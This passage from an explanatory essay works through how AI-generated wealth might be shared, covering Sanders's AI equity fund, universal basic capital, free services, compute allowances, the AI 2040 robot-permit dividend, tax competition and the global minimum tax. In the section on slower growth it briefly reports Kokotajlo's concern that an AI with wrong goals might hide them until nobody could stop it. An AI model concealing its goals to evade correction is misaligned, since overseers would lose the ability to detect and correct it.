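A payment of $1,000 a month would need a much bigger fund. The size needed depends on the share of its value that the fund can pay out each year.

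| Paid out each year | Fund needed for $1,000 a year | Fund needed for $1,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (Sanders's bill, Alaska's limit) | $6.9 trillion | $82 trillion |
| 3% (Norway's rule) | $11.4 trillion | $137 trillion |
| 0.5% | $69 trillion | $823 trillion |

If it paid out 5 per cent a year, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion, or two and a half years of American output. If it owned half of every AI company, the companies together would have to be worth about $165 trillion, nearly twelve times what Sanders's estimate implies. They could reach that value in an economy with far more machines. If the shares returned 15 per cent a year, the fund would grow by 10 per cent a year after the payout and reach $82 trillion in about 26 years. With a 7 per cent return and the same payout, it would take more than 120 years.

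The smaller stakes under discussion in Washington would pay each person very little. A 5 per cent stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and pay each person about $100 a year. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. A 5 per cent payout on that stake would come to about $9 per person.

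The last row of the table matters because a fund needs cash to pay people and can't distribute the paper value of its shares. Sanders told reporters that the cash would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. Cameron points out that a 5 per cent payout is about ten times the usual dividend on technology shares. At a yield of 0.5 per cent, the $7 trillion fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person.

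The commission could press companies to pay higher dividends. But private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than this year's total AI-related investment in the United States, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at close to $600 billion.

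Alaska and Norway can sell some of their investments when they need cash, but Sanders's bill would bar payouts that require selling shares. Congress would also have to approve the money every year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. The $1,000 is therefore better read as an estimate of what the fund might eventually pay than as a promised dividend.

### Why people might lose their shares again

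Universal basic capital avoids the yearly vote because citizens own the shares themselves. Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", and Trump Accounts filled with AI shares would be a version for children. Growiec and colleagues describe another design, in which large companies transfer part of their market value to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone.

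If people can sell their shares, ownership may become concentrated again. Someone with a medical bill or a debt will often take £10,000 now over £500 a year, and most buyers will already be rich. If 3 per cent of the remaining small owners sold all their shares each year, half of the original small owners would have none after 23 years. In a fully automated economy, they would have no wages to buy shares again. Their children would also start with nothing if the state handed out shares only once.

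Russia tried something like this in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell their vouchers, and many quickly did, for little money, while inflation was very high. A small number of insiders and investors ended up controlling much of Russian industry, partly because of the vouchers and partly because the state sold some of its best companies to well-connected buyers a few years later.

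Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should be able to transfer these holdings or accumulate more than their own share. Otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality.

The American economist John Roemer worked out a way to do this in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every citizen would receive the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood. People could use them only to buy shares in investment funds, which would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. Shareholders would receive dividends in money and could swap one fund's shares for another's, but they couldn't sell their shares for cash. When someone died, their holdings would go back to the state, which would issue coupons to the next generation.

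Share prices in coupons would still rise and fall, showing which companies investors thought were well run. Rich people couldn't buy poor people's shares, because money doesn't buy coupons. But this restriction would need careful enforcement. If a lender could advance someone £8,000 in return for all their future dividends, the borrower would in effect have sold the shares. Courts would have to refuse to enforce such contracts, and people who really needed a lump sum would lose a way to get one.

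The effect on inequality is easy to calculate for an economy in which all income comes from capital. If everyone holds an equal part of a fraction u of the capital, and the rest stays with its present owners, then:

new Gini = (1 − u) × old Gini

If the Gini coefficient for share ownership is 0.9, spreading half the shares equally would reduce it to 0.45. A 50 per cent tax on capital income would also halve the Gini coefficient for income from capital if the state paid out the revenue equally. So if people can't sell their shares, universal basic capital is very similar to a basic income funded by a tax on capital income.

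Growiec and colleagues still see two advantages in ownership. The payment rises automatically with the capital stock, and owners may have less reason to hide their income or lobby against the payment. They call this second point speculative. The payment keeps pace with the capital stock only if citizens also get a share of new companies and new investment. Suppose citizens start with half of all capital and spend part of their returns, so their holdings grow by 2 per cent a year, while private owners earn 7 per cent and reinvest everything. After 30 years the citizens' share would fall to about 19 per cent.

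A citizen's own shares might also be harder for a later government to take away than a payment from the budget.

### Whether companies would still invest

The new shares in Sanders's bill would reduce the value of existing shareholders' stakes. If 100 shares are worth $10 each and the company gives the government another 100, each share is then worth $5. Axios asks whether diluting pension savers' holdings would take money from the same people the bill is meant to help.

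Most people would not lose more than they gain. A $7 trillion fund is worth about $20,400 per person, and only people who own more than $40,800 of AI shares would lose more than that. Few Americans own that much, since the poorer half of households own only about 1 per cent of company shares. But a retired couple with $200,000 of AI shares in their pension would lose $100,000, and their part of the fund would be worth about $41,000.

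A transfer of existing shares need not reduce investment if investors believe it will happen only once. But Sanders's tax would continue after the first transfer, because a covered company would have to give the fund one free share for every new share it issued.

Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million to build a data centre. It has to sell investors $100 million of new shares and give the fund another $100 million worth. Existing shareholders therefore lose money unless the data centre adds at least $200 million to the company's value. Without the tax, $101 million would be enough. Established companies could pay for the data centre from profits or loans, which the tax doesn't affect, but young companies depend heavily on selling shares and paying staff with them.

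The bill would also be a problem for start-ups, because the government would take half the company once its AI receipts passed $200 million a year, but investors would bear the whole loss if it failed. A cash-flow tax is fairer to investors because the state pays part of the cost at the start. Exempting shares that companies sell for new money, or having the fund pay for its part of them, could improve the bill.

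The government could also buy the shares at the market price, which would be fair to shareholders but expensive. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money. If it borrowed $7 trillion at 4.5 per cent, it would owe $315 billion a year in interest. A 5 per cent annual payout from the shares would be $350 billion, leaving only $35 billion for the public.

### A possible fight in court

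The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional if it became law. They could argue that it takes private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

Supporters would reply that Congress has wide powers to tax and that a tax isn't normally a taking, which is probably why the bill presents the charge as an excise on AI activity. But once a company passes the $200 million threshold, it owes half of its shares however much AI it sells, and it can't pay in cash. That makes the charge look more like a transfer of ownership than most taxes do, so the outcome would be hard to predict.

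### A stake in return for a grid connection

A government could avoid much of the legal risk by exchanging something it controls for shares. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes such an exchange through a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private company.

Byrne gives electricity as an example of what the state can offer. In Britain, 315 data-centre projects have applied for grid connections, and the grid operator has offered companies like Microsoft connection dates as late as 2033. If a data centre would make £50 million a year, connecting it five years sooner would be worth about £250 million. Its owner could give the fund £100 million of shares in return and still be much better off, or could decline the deal and wait for a connection as usual.

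Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* similar terms for companies that receive large public research grants, computing power or contracts. These companies would hand over 1 to 5 per cent of their shares.

Deals like these would build up a fund slowly and wouldn't cover companies that need nothing from the state. They might also give the government a reason to keep the queue for the grid long, since companies pay more to skip a long queue than a short one. Byrne's fund, which is still only a proposal, would expand a public AI fund that Britain launched this year with £500 million, or about £7 per resident.

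### Depending on a few share prices

The Congressional Research Service reports that eight technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It also notes that investors overspent on canals, railways and the early internet before prices crashed. If AI shares halved in value, a payout of $1,020 based on their value would fall to $510.

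Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but it wouldn't help a family that had come to rely on the payment. The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value during that year, so averaging over a longer period would help a little. With a five-year average, which Alaska uses, halving the share price would reduce the payout by only a tenth in the first year.

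There is also a good argument for taking this risk. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood's view that AI shares could insure people against uncertainty about how AI develops. The shares should be valuable if AI replaces most workers, which is just when people would need the income. If AI disappoints, the shares will do badly, but most people will still have their wages.

The insurance works only if the fund owns whatever becomes scarce. If chips, robots and land earned most of the income, a fund that held only model developers would pay little even though wages had collapsed. Sanders's bill partly deals with this by covering data centres, chips and robotics. OpenAI's idea of also investing in companies that use AI would spread the risk further.

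### When the regulator owns the company

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they grow, and it also decides which models they may release. OpenAI's offer of a 5 per cent stake to the US government became public days after the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The Financial Express quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who fears that a government with such stakes would become "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public.

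The government already has a financial interest in these companies, because it taxes their profits. It takes about 14.5 per cent, based on Nayebi's figure for the effective rate of federal corporation tax. A 5 per cent shareholding would add modestly to that interest, but a 50 per cent shareholding would be several times larger than it. Corporation tax also applies to all companies, so it gives officials less reason than a shareholding would to protect a few of them from new competitors.

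Sanders's bill tries to solve the problem by having the fund's directors put the public's interests before profit. But directors who slow a company down also reduce the value of its shares and dividends. Cameron argues that the government can't use the same shares for long both to restrain AI companies and to raise money. He overstates the conflict, since a safer company might also be worth more in the long run, but the $7 trillion estimate depends on investors valuing the companies just as highly if the government controlled half the votes.

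The American Action Forum also worries that the bill could reduce competition. American law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two rival companies, because the companies might stop competing. The bill would put representatives of one commission on the boards of all the big AI companies. It prohibits the commission from coordinating rivals, but that ban would be hard to enforce when all the representatives had the same goals.

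Norway mostly avoids these conflicts because its fund invests only abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. An American AI fund could hardly do the same because so many of the leading companies are American. It could hold non-voting shares, which would leave safety rules to Congress and the regulators. The government would then have less power over the companies than Sanders wants, but it would still profit from regulating them lightly.

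## Free services, compute allowances and permits to build robots

Besides sending cheques or taking stakes in AI companies, a government could share out what machines produce by making some necessities free or giving everyone an allowance of computing power. It could also limit how many robots companies may build, auction the permits and distribute the proceeds.

### Free homes, meals, buses and broadband

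Jonathan Portes, Howard Reed and Andrew Percy set out universal basic services in *Social prosperity for the future* (2017), a proposal for Britain from University College London (UCL). The seven services were health care, education, legal and democratic services, shelter, food, transport and information. Britain already funded the first three, so their cost estimate covers the other four.

| Service | What people would get | Cost per year |
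| --- | --- | --- |
| Shelter | 1.5 million new social homes, free of rent, for people in need | £13 billion |
| Food | A third of all meals for 2.2 million households that struggle to afford food | £4 billion |
| Transport | Free local buses | £5 billion |
| Information | Basic phone and internet access and the television licence | £20 billion |

The services' total cost of £42 billion was about 2 per cent of British output. Portes, Reed and Percy would have raised the money by taxing income above £4,300 a year instead of about £11,800. They estimated that the services could save someone who relied on all of them up to £126 a week.

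Paying £126 a week in cash to all 66 million residents would have cost about £430 billion, ten times as much as the services. The services look cheap mainly because few people would get the whole package. The homes and meals would go only to households in need, so at most half of the new services would be universal.

Free provision works better than cash when sellers can't easily supply more. If a town has 1,000 flats and 1,100 households, giving everyone an extra £100 a month will mostly raise rents, and 100 households will still have no flat. Building 100 public flats would end the shortage. Some evidence for this comes from Mexico, where the government gave some villages boxes of food and others cash of similar value. In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (2019), Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran found that prices ended up lower in the villages that got food. The price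 difference was worth another 11 per cent of the transfer for consumers, at the expense of local producers.

Equal cash payments also work badly when needs differ a lot. A healthy person may spend almost none of a £3,000 payment on medicine, while someone else needs a £100,000 operation. Private insurance could spread that cost, but insurers make more money if they avoid people who are likely to fall ill.

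Free services waste resources when people take things they value at less than their cost. If a meal costs £5 to make and the person eating it would have paid only £2, giving that person £5 would have done them more good. Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, made public transport free for residents in 2013. Use rose by 14 per cent in a year, but some of the new passengers had previously walked.

Automation would reduce the waste that occurs when people use free services they value at less than the cost of providing them. If robots could make a meal for 10p, giving it to someone who barely wanted it would waste at most 10p. A free flat by the sea would still occupy land that another household might want much more, so cheap machine labour strengthens the case for free meals and buses more than the case for free housing.

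Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies and favours cash, paid through a negative income tax that tops up low incomes and reduces the top-up as earnings rise. The ranking comes from an evaluation by multiple software agents, so it is much weaker evidence than a trial. A government could also combine free services with cash, making health care and buses free for everyone and giving people cash for their other needs.

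### A slice of GPT-7

In early 2024, Sam Altman predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that compute would be "the currency of the future" (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). That May, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a basic income. Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*). TechSpot notes that he gave no further details.

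By May 2026 he was speaking more broadly of a stake in what AI produces. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper also called for a "Right to AI", which Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded* compares to earlier national commitments to literacy and rural electrification. A stake pays its owner an income, but a right to use AI may be worth little to someone who needs money for rent.

How much a compute allowance differs from cash depends largely on whether people can sell it. Suppose everyone gets 100 hours a year on an AI chip, and an hour rents for $2. If people can sell the hours, the allowance is worth $200 a year to everybody, including those who never use AI. Most people would probably sell through a broker, and the state could get the same result by renting out the chips itself and sending everyone the money. The allowance is then a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute.

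If people can't sell their compute hours, the allowance is a voucher. Someone who receives $200 worth of compute and would have spent $50 on AI anyway saves that $50 and can spend it on food. The other $150 worth probably benefits them only a little, since they weren't willing to pay for it. A voucher for one company's model would also guarantee that company customers.

An equal share of today's compute would be worth very little. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, they can supply each of 8.2 billion people with about 53 chip-hours a year. At $2 an hour, each person's share would be worth $107 a year, or $11 if only a tenth of the chips were shared.

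Cheaper compute affects an allowance differently depending on whether it is a fixed number of hours or a fixed share of total capacity. In the table below, both kinds start at 100 hours worth $200, and total capacity then triples.

| Price of a chip-hour | Value of a fixed 100 hours | Value of a fixed share (now 300 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles to $4 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Halves to $1 | $100 | $300 |
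| Falls to $0.50 | $50 | $150 |

An allowance set as a fixed share of compute capacity gains value only if total spending on compute rises, so capacity has to grow faster than the price of compute falls. That seems likely as long as companies keep finding profitable work for AI agents. An allowance set as a fixed number of compute hours loses value whenever the price falls.

People who use their hours instead of selling them may do better than the table suggests. If new models need a tenth as much computing per task, 100 hours will do ten times as much work, even if their market price halves. But people without wages would have to sell most of their allowance to buy food and housing, so the market price would matter more to them.

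Someone also has to supply the compute. If the state made data centres hand over a tenth of their capacity, it would in effect be collecting a 10 per cent compute tax in chip-hours.

### How Plan A would pay a dividend

A government could fix the number of robots with permits and let companies bid up the price, rather than tax robots and let companies decide how many to build. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines such a permit scheme with a treaty. It comes from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting non-profit whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, but its account of what would follow from the deal is meant as a forecast.

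The countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones, where their production of robots and compute can at most quadruple each year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review. At today's power use per chip, that much compute would draw about 10,000 GW, half of current human energy use, so the scenario depends on far more efficient chips.

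Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction the permits and companies can trade them. Demand is so strong that a robot permit costs about $200,000. Without a cap, companies would keep building robots until each one earned only a normal return. The cap stops them sooner, so each robot earns a rent, and the auction collects much of that rent for the public.

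The state could give that value to someone else. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a separate proposal, would limit AI computation to cut emissions and let academics and smaller companies profit from using less. Plan A pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The first two columns of the table below show amounts from Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* The other columns show the cost of paying an assumed 260 million adults and how it compares with today's output of $33 trillion.

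| Year | Dividend per adult | Total cost | Multiple of today's American output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2032 | $45,000 | $12 trillion | 0.35 |
| 2035 | $1 million | $260 trillion | 8 |
| 2040 | $10 million | $2,600 trillion | 79 |

The first payment is consistent with the permit price. If 60 million of the 80 million robots were new in 2032, and each new robot needed a $200,000 permit, the robot permits alone would raise $12 trillion.

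The later payments depend on extraordinary growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put growth at about 85 per cent in 2032–33 and say that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. According to the review, growth then stays a little above 80 per cent a year until 2039. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and says that nobody on the team is an economist.

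Published figures for the dividend also disagree. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that the payment is tied to compute and rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, but compute growing fourfold a year would rise only 16-fold. The Benzinga figures are more reliable, because the review also gives $45,000 for 2032.

### What a tighter cap does to revenue

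Suppose ten companies each want one robot permit for a year. After paying for the robot, one company would gain £100,000 from a permit, another £90,000, and so on down to £10,000. Each bids what the permit is worth to it, and all the winners pay the lowest winning bid.

| Permits sold | Price | Revenue | Gain left to the companies | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | £0 | £0 | £550,000 | £550,000 |
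| 8 | £30,000 | £240,000 | £280,000 | £520,000 |
| 6 | £50,000 | £300,000 | £150,000 | £450,000 |
| 4 | £70,000 | £280,000 | £60,000 | £340,000 |
| 2 | £90,000 | £180,000 | £10,000 | £190,000 |

Cutting the number from eight to six raises revenue, because the price goes up by two-thirds and sales fall by only a quarter. Cutting it from four to two lowers revenue, because sales halve and the price rises by less than a third. Even the cut from eight to six leaves the country as a whole £70,000 a year worse off, because the state gains £60,000 but the companies lose £130,000.

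When robots make more robots, a country with stricter limits on building them falls further behind each year. If one country lets its robot stock quadruple each year and another lets its stock double, the first will have eight times as many robots after three years, assuming they started with the same number. The stricter country would then need an annual charge per robot eight times as high to raise the same revenue.

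If factories couldn't build robots fast enough to reach the cap, permits would be worthless and there would be no dividend. A cap that allows fourfold growth a year might be too loose. AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and Binder's shortest doubling time for an automated economy, nine months, is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year. Robots could multiply faster than the rest of the economy for a few years, though, because there are so few of them now.

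In contrast, *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that permits would cost more than $200,000 on the scenario's assumptions. A robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would save about $263,000 a year, enough to pay for a $200,000 permit and a $30,000 robot in under 11 months. The saving would shrink, though, as millions of robots pushed wages down.

### Counting chips and robots

Governments could probably enforce a cap on chips more easily than a cap on robots. About 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. The rules needn't cover phones or laptops. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices can't contain one.

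*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave 750,000 of 50 million H100-equivalents untraced. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the untraced chips would take more than a decade to become a decisive threat, but says its own team had differing intuitions about this.

Robots have no standard unit of measurement, as computing has with operations per second, the AI Futures Project admits. If each permit covered one robot, companies would build one machine with eight arms instead of four with two. With permits at $200,000 and robots at $30,000, companies would also have a strong reason to register robots as something else. The group has asked other researchers to find a workable measure or a different way to limit growth.

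According to the review, the robot cap will probably be the hardest part of the treaty to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, but the United States would object to a limit based on existing stocks because it would preserve that lead. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. It also argues that 2032 may be too late to protect workers, since it forecasts a large shock to jobs around 2031 without regulation.

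Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more broadly that Plan A needs the United States to direct industry as China does, and China to open its records to inspection as American firms do. The plan relies on outside evaluators for technical knowledge, but they can't give a government legal authority or the capacity to enforce its rules. This is also a serious problem for the dividend, because a government can't collect licence fees on robots if it can't stop people from using unlicensed ones.

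Tom Davidson, whose work on an industrial explosion assumes that robots could build robots, worries that if the deal fails, countries that go back to racing would have far more compute than before, because permits let it keep growing. He calls this "dry tinder". Under Plan A, governments would respond by destroying the data centres built since the deal, which would also destroy much of what pays for the dividend.

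### Slower growth in return for safety

Under the cap, robots produce less than they could. An economy that quadrupled every year would be 16 times as large after two years, while one that doubled every year would take four years to reach that size. If the cap made that difference, it would delay reaching that size by two years, and delay reaching larger sizes by longer. Later growth could not restore the time lost by people who died or stayed poor during the delay.

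Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people can benefit from the growth only if they avoid the risks. In the interview with Rodriguez, he argued that making superintelligence safe would take much longer than a few months, because an AI with the wrong goals might hide them until nobody could stop it. *Introducing Plan A* adds that even with a slowdown, the economy would grow faster than many opponents of a slowdown expect it to grow without one.

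This is a good reply to someone who shares Kokotajlo's view of the danger. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. Given those estimates, a few years' delay is a small loss compared with the reduction in risk. Someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent with or without the plan would see only the lost output. The review leans towards the view that the safety problem is modestly easier than the AI Futures Project believes, but it still largely endorses the plan.

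The group puts the probability that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo has revised his view of the odds at least once since publication, according to Lawfare. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A country could auction robot permits in the same way without waiting for a treaty, but it would raise less money if companies could build their robots somewhere that didn't charge for permits.

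## Capital that can move and countries without AI companies

A country that taxes machines more heavily than its neighbours do may lose machines to them. Trammell and Patel think this risk is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital more lightly than wages. An investor can send money abroad without leaving home, but most workers would have to emigrate to escape a tax on their pay.

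### A tax rise in one of two countries

Suppose countries A and B each have £1 trillion of machines, which earn 10 per cent a year, or £100 billion. Each country taxes that income at 20 per cent and collects £20 billion. A then raises its rate to 40 per cent, and some of its capital moves to B, where it still earns 10 per cent.

| Share of A's capital that leaves | A's revenue | B's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
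| None | £40 billion | £20 billion |
| 30% | £28 billion | £26 billion |
| 50% | £20 billion | £30 billion |
| 60% | £16 billion | £32 billion |

A's revenue rises only if less than half of its capital leaves. The break-even share is 1 − (old rate/new rate), so a smaller rise, from 20 to 25 per cent, would bring in no extra revenue once a fifth had left. B gains without changing its rate, which gives it a reason to keep that rate low. If both countries charged 40 per cent, owners would have no reason to move their capital, and each country would collect £40 billion.

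Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital leave high-tax countries faster. They imagine an investor who has the same amount in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. With a return of 5 per cent, the investor has twice as much there as in the other country after around a decade. With a return of 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Factories that don't need skilled workers could also operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space, where no country collects tax.

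Other countries can put pressure on a tax haven fairly easily today, because havens have few people and therefore small economies. If robots did all the work, a haven that attracted enough of them could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel see some hope in AI that could monitor tax agreements and make threats against cheats more credible, but they call that hope tenuous.

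### What can leave and what has to stay

Profits move most easily, because a company only has to change its accounts. Suppose an AI company earns £100 million in a country with a 25 per cent tax. It transfers its patents and model weights (the numbers that training produces) to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent tax, and pays that subsidiary a £90 million licence fee. Their combined tax bill falls from £25 million to £7 million, although the staff, chips and customers have not moved. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, call such internal prices easy to manipulate and suggest using a formula to divide a company's worldwide profit between countries instead.

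Land, power stations and finished data centres can't move, but the owner of a power station or data centre can build the next one elsewhere. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, as in Albrecht's example, they are worth about a third of their price after three years. A heavy tax on data centres might therefore raise a lot at first and much less once the chips needed replacing. The building, power supply and grid connection last longer, so a country with plenty of electricity could tax data centres more heavily before companies left.

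### Losing the low-wage route out of poverty

Over the past half-century, the most successful way for a poor country to become rich has been to export goods manufactured with cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of South Korea, whose advisers told it to specialise in rice. It built up industry instead and moved from simple products to more complex ones. Factory exports gave East Asian countries jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and practical knowledge.

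That route depends on low wages being an advantage. Suppose a worker sews 20 shirts a day for 25 cents each, earning $5, and spends $3 of it on imported food for a family. If a robot abroad can sew a shirt for 10 cents, the worker can compete only by accepting $2 a day, which no longer covers the food. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a crowded country with poor farmland could fall back into hunger this way. People who buy shirts gain from the lower price, but many of them live in other countries.

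Korinek and Stiglitz suggest other routes, including tourism, care work and AI advice for farmers. In 2021 they also suggested call centres and labelling images for AI systems. They warned that machines might take over such work, and AI models can now do much of it.

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end catch-up growth. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because they had many workers who could produce far more with imported equipment and methods. Full automation would remove that advantage, and incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. If one country has $10,000 of capital per person and another has $200,000, and both stocks grow by 20 per cent a year, the second stays twenty times as rich.

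Some poor countries could earn money from natural resources. For example, American companies are building data centres in the Gulf for its energy. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. Foreign investors could also build robot factories in a poor country and take the profits home. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, income that goes to foreign owners does no more for local people than income that goes to AI systems acting for themselves. The country would still collect any tax or rent it could charge, and its people would benefit from cheaper goods.

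### A simulation of 17 regions

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (March 2024), Benzell and Ye estimated how large these effects might be. Their model divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions. Simulated people work, save, have children and retire, and investors can move capital between regions. Companies choose between their existing technology and a newer one that uses more capital and less labour.

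In the main scenario, automation proceeds ten times as fast as it has recently, and capital's share of American income rises from 34 to 60 per cent by 2060. American output in 2050 is more than 70 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, but world output hardly changes. Companies in rich countries compete for a limited supply of investment, which raises interest rates. Companies in countries with cheap labour gain less from the new machines, so they put off buying them and lose investors.

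Benzell and Ye also tested an American UBI of $5,000 a year. Paying for it with a higher corporate tax in the United States alone made every group worse off, because companies left and the tax base shrank. Paying for it with income or consumption taxes helped the lowest-earning 76 per cent of Americans but lowered output by about 2 to 3 per cent by 2050. They note that a corporate tax would work better if countries raised it together.

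Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, ran an updated version with newer population forecasts. In its fast scenario, capital's share of American income reaches 60 per cent by 2050. The table gives output in trillions of 2017 dollars.

| Region | 2050, recent trends | 2050, fast automation | 2100, recent trends | 2100, fast automation |
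| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 46.0 | 87.5 | 110.7 | 238.0 |
| China | 61.9 | 51.2 | 114.6 | 159.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (without South Africa) | 10.0 | 8.0 | 29.8 | 23.0 |
| World | 321.7 | 328.1 | 767.5 | 941.7 |

Sub-Saharan Africa never adopts the new technology in this scenario. Its economy still grows almost ninefold between 2017 and 2100, but its output per person falls from 5.9 per cent of the American level to 1.6 per cent.

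The results for China are hard to believe. In the model, China waits until 2042 to adopt the new technology because its labour is cheap, yet Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The model also leaves out robots that build robots, which could end the shortage of capital much sooner. That might help Africa get machines, but it wouldn't give Africans ownership of them. I trust the direction of the African result more than its size.

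### Taxing AI where people use it

A country without AI companies can still tax its own residents' spending on AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, count this as a main advantage of their proposal, because a company can't escape the tax by moving its chips or headquarters and would have to give up its customers in that country. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar idea for public funds, where a company would contribute according to its sales in the country.

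A tax on AI spending raises little in countries where customers are poor. If people in a country spend an average of $5 a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax raises 50 cents per person. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same objection to dividing companies' profits among countries by sales alone.

Powerful countries may also object. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments haven't given up on an agreement, though. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that they have asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to plan further work.

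### The 15 per cent minimum tax

The existing agreement on corporate tax sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent for companies with yearly revenue above €750 million. If a company books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, another €10 million is due. That country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

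On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions behind the tax agreed a package of changes to its rules (OECD, *international community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*). Companies with American parents no longer face the two back-up rules, although they must still pay domestic top-up taxes, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). The United States has its own minimum tax rules, and the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reports that no other country had the same status at that point. Because many leading AI companies are American, the exemption removes much of the pressure other countries could have put on them.

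The tax raises money, but much of it is going to places where companies book profits, and many of those places are already rich. Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to the Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, as Speck (2026) notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* Collecting the tax also takes administrative capacity. Indonesia identified 22,662 taxpayers that the rules probably cover, but only a quarter had complied by October, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

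A minimum rate limits tax competition only below that rate. In the example of A and B, a 15 per cent minimum would change nothing, because B already charges 20. A minimum of 35 per cent would let A charge 40 with much less risk of losing its machines. The current rules also have a gap that would grow with automation. From 2033, companies can exempt profit equal to 5 per cent of the value of their physical assets. A robot factory with €1 billion of equipment and €100 million of profit could exempt half of the profit.

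### A basic income for the whole world

Korinek and Stiglitz say they would welcome a basic income that covered every citizen of the world equally. Paying 8.2 billion people $1,000 a year would cost $8.2 trillion, or nearly 7 per cent of world output, assuming output of about $120 trillion. The payment would be small in a rich country but would nearly double the income of someone living on $3 a day. If world output grew tenfold, the same payment would take 0.7 per cent of it.

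When a new technology creates winners and losers within a country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for doing this across borders, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also commit themselves to sharing without waiting for governments. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding promise to donate part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if they ever became extremely large. The promise takes effect when annual profit passes a set share of world output. Their illustrative brackets work like income tax bands:

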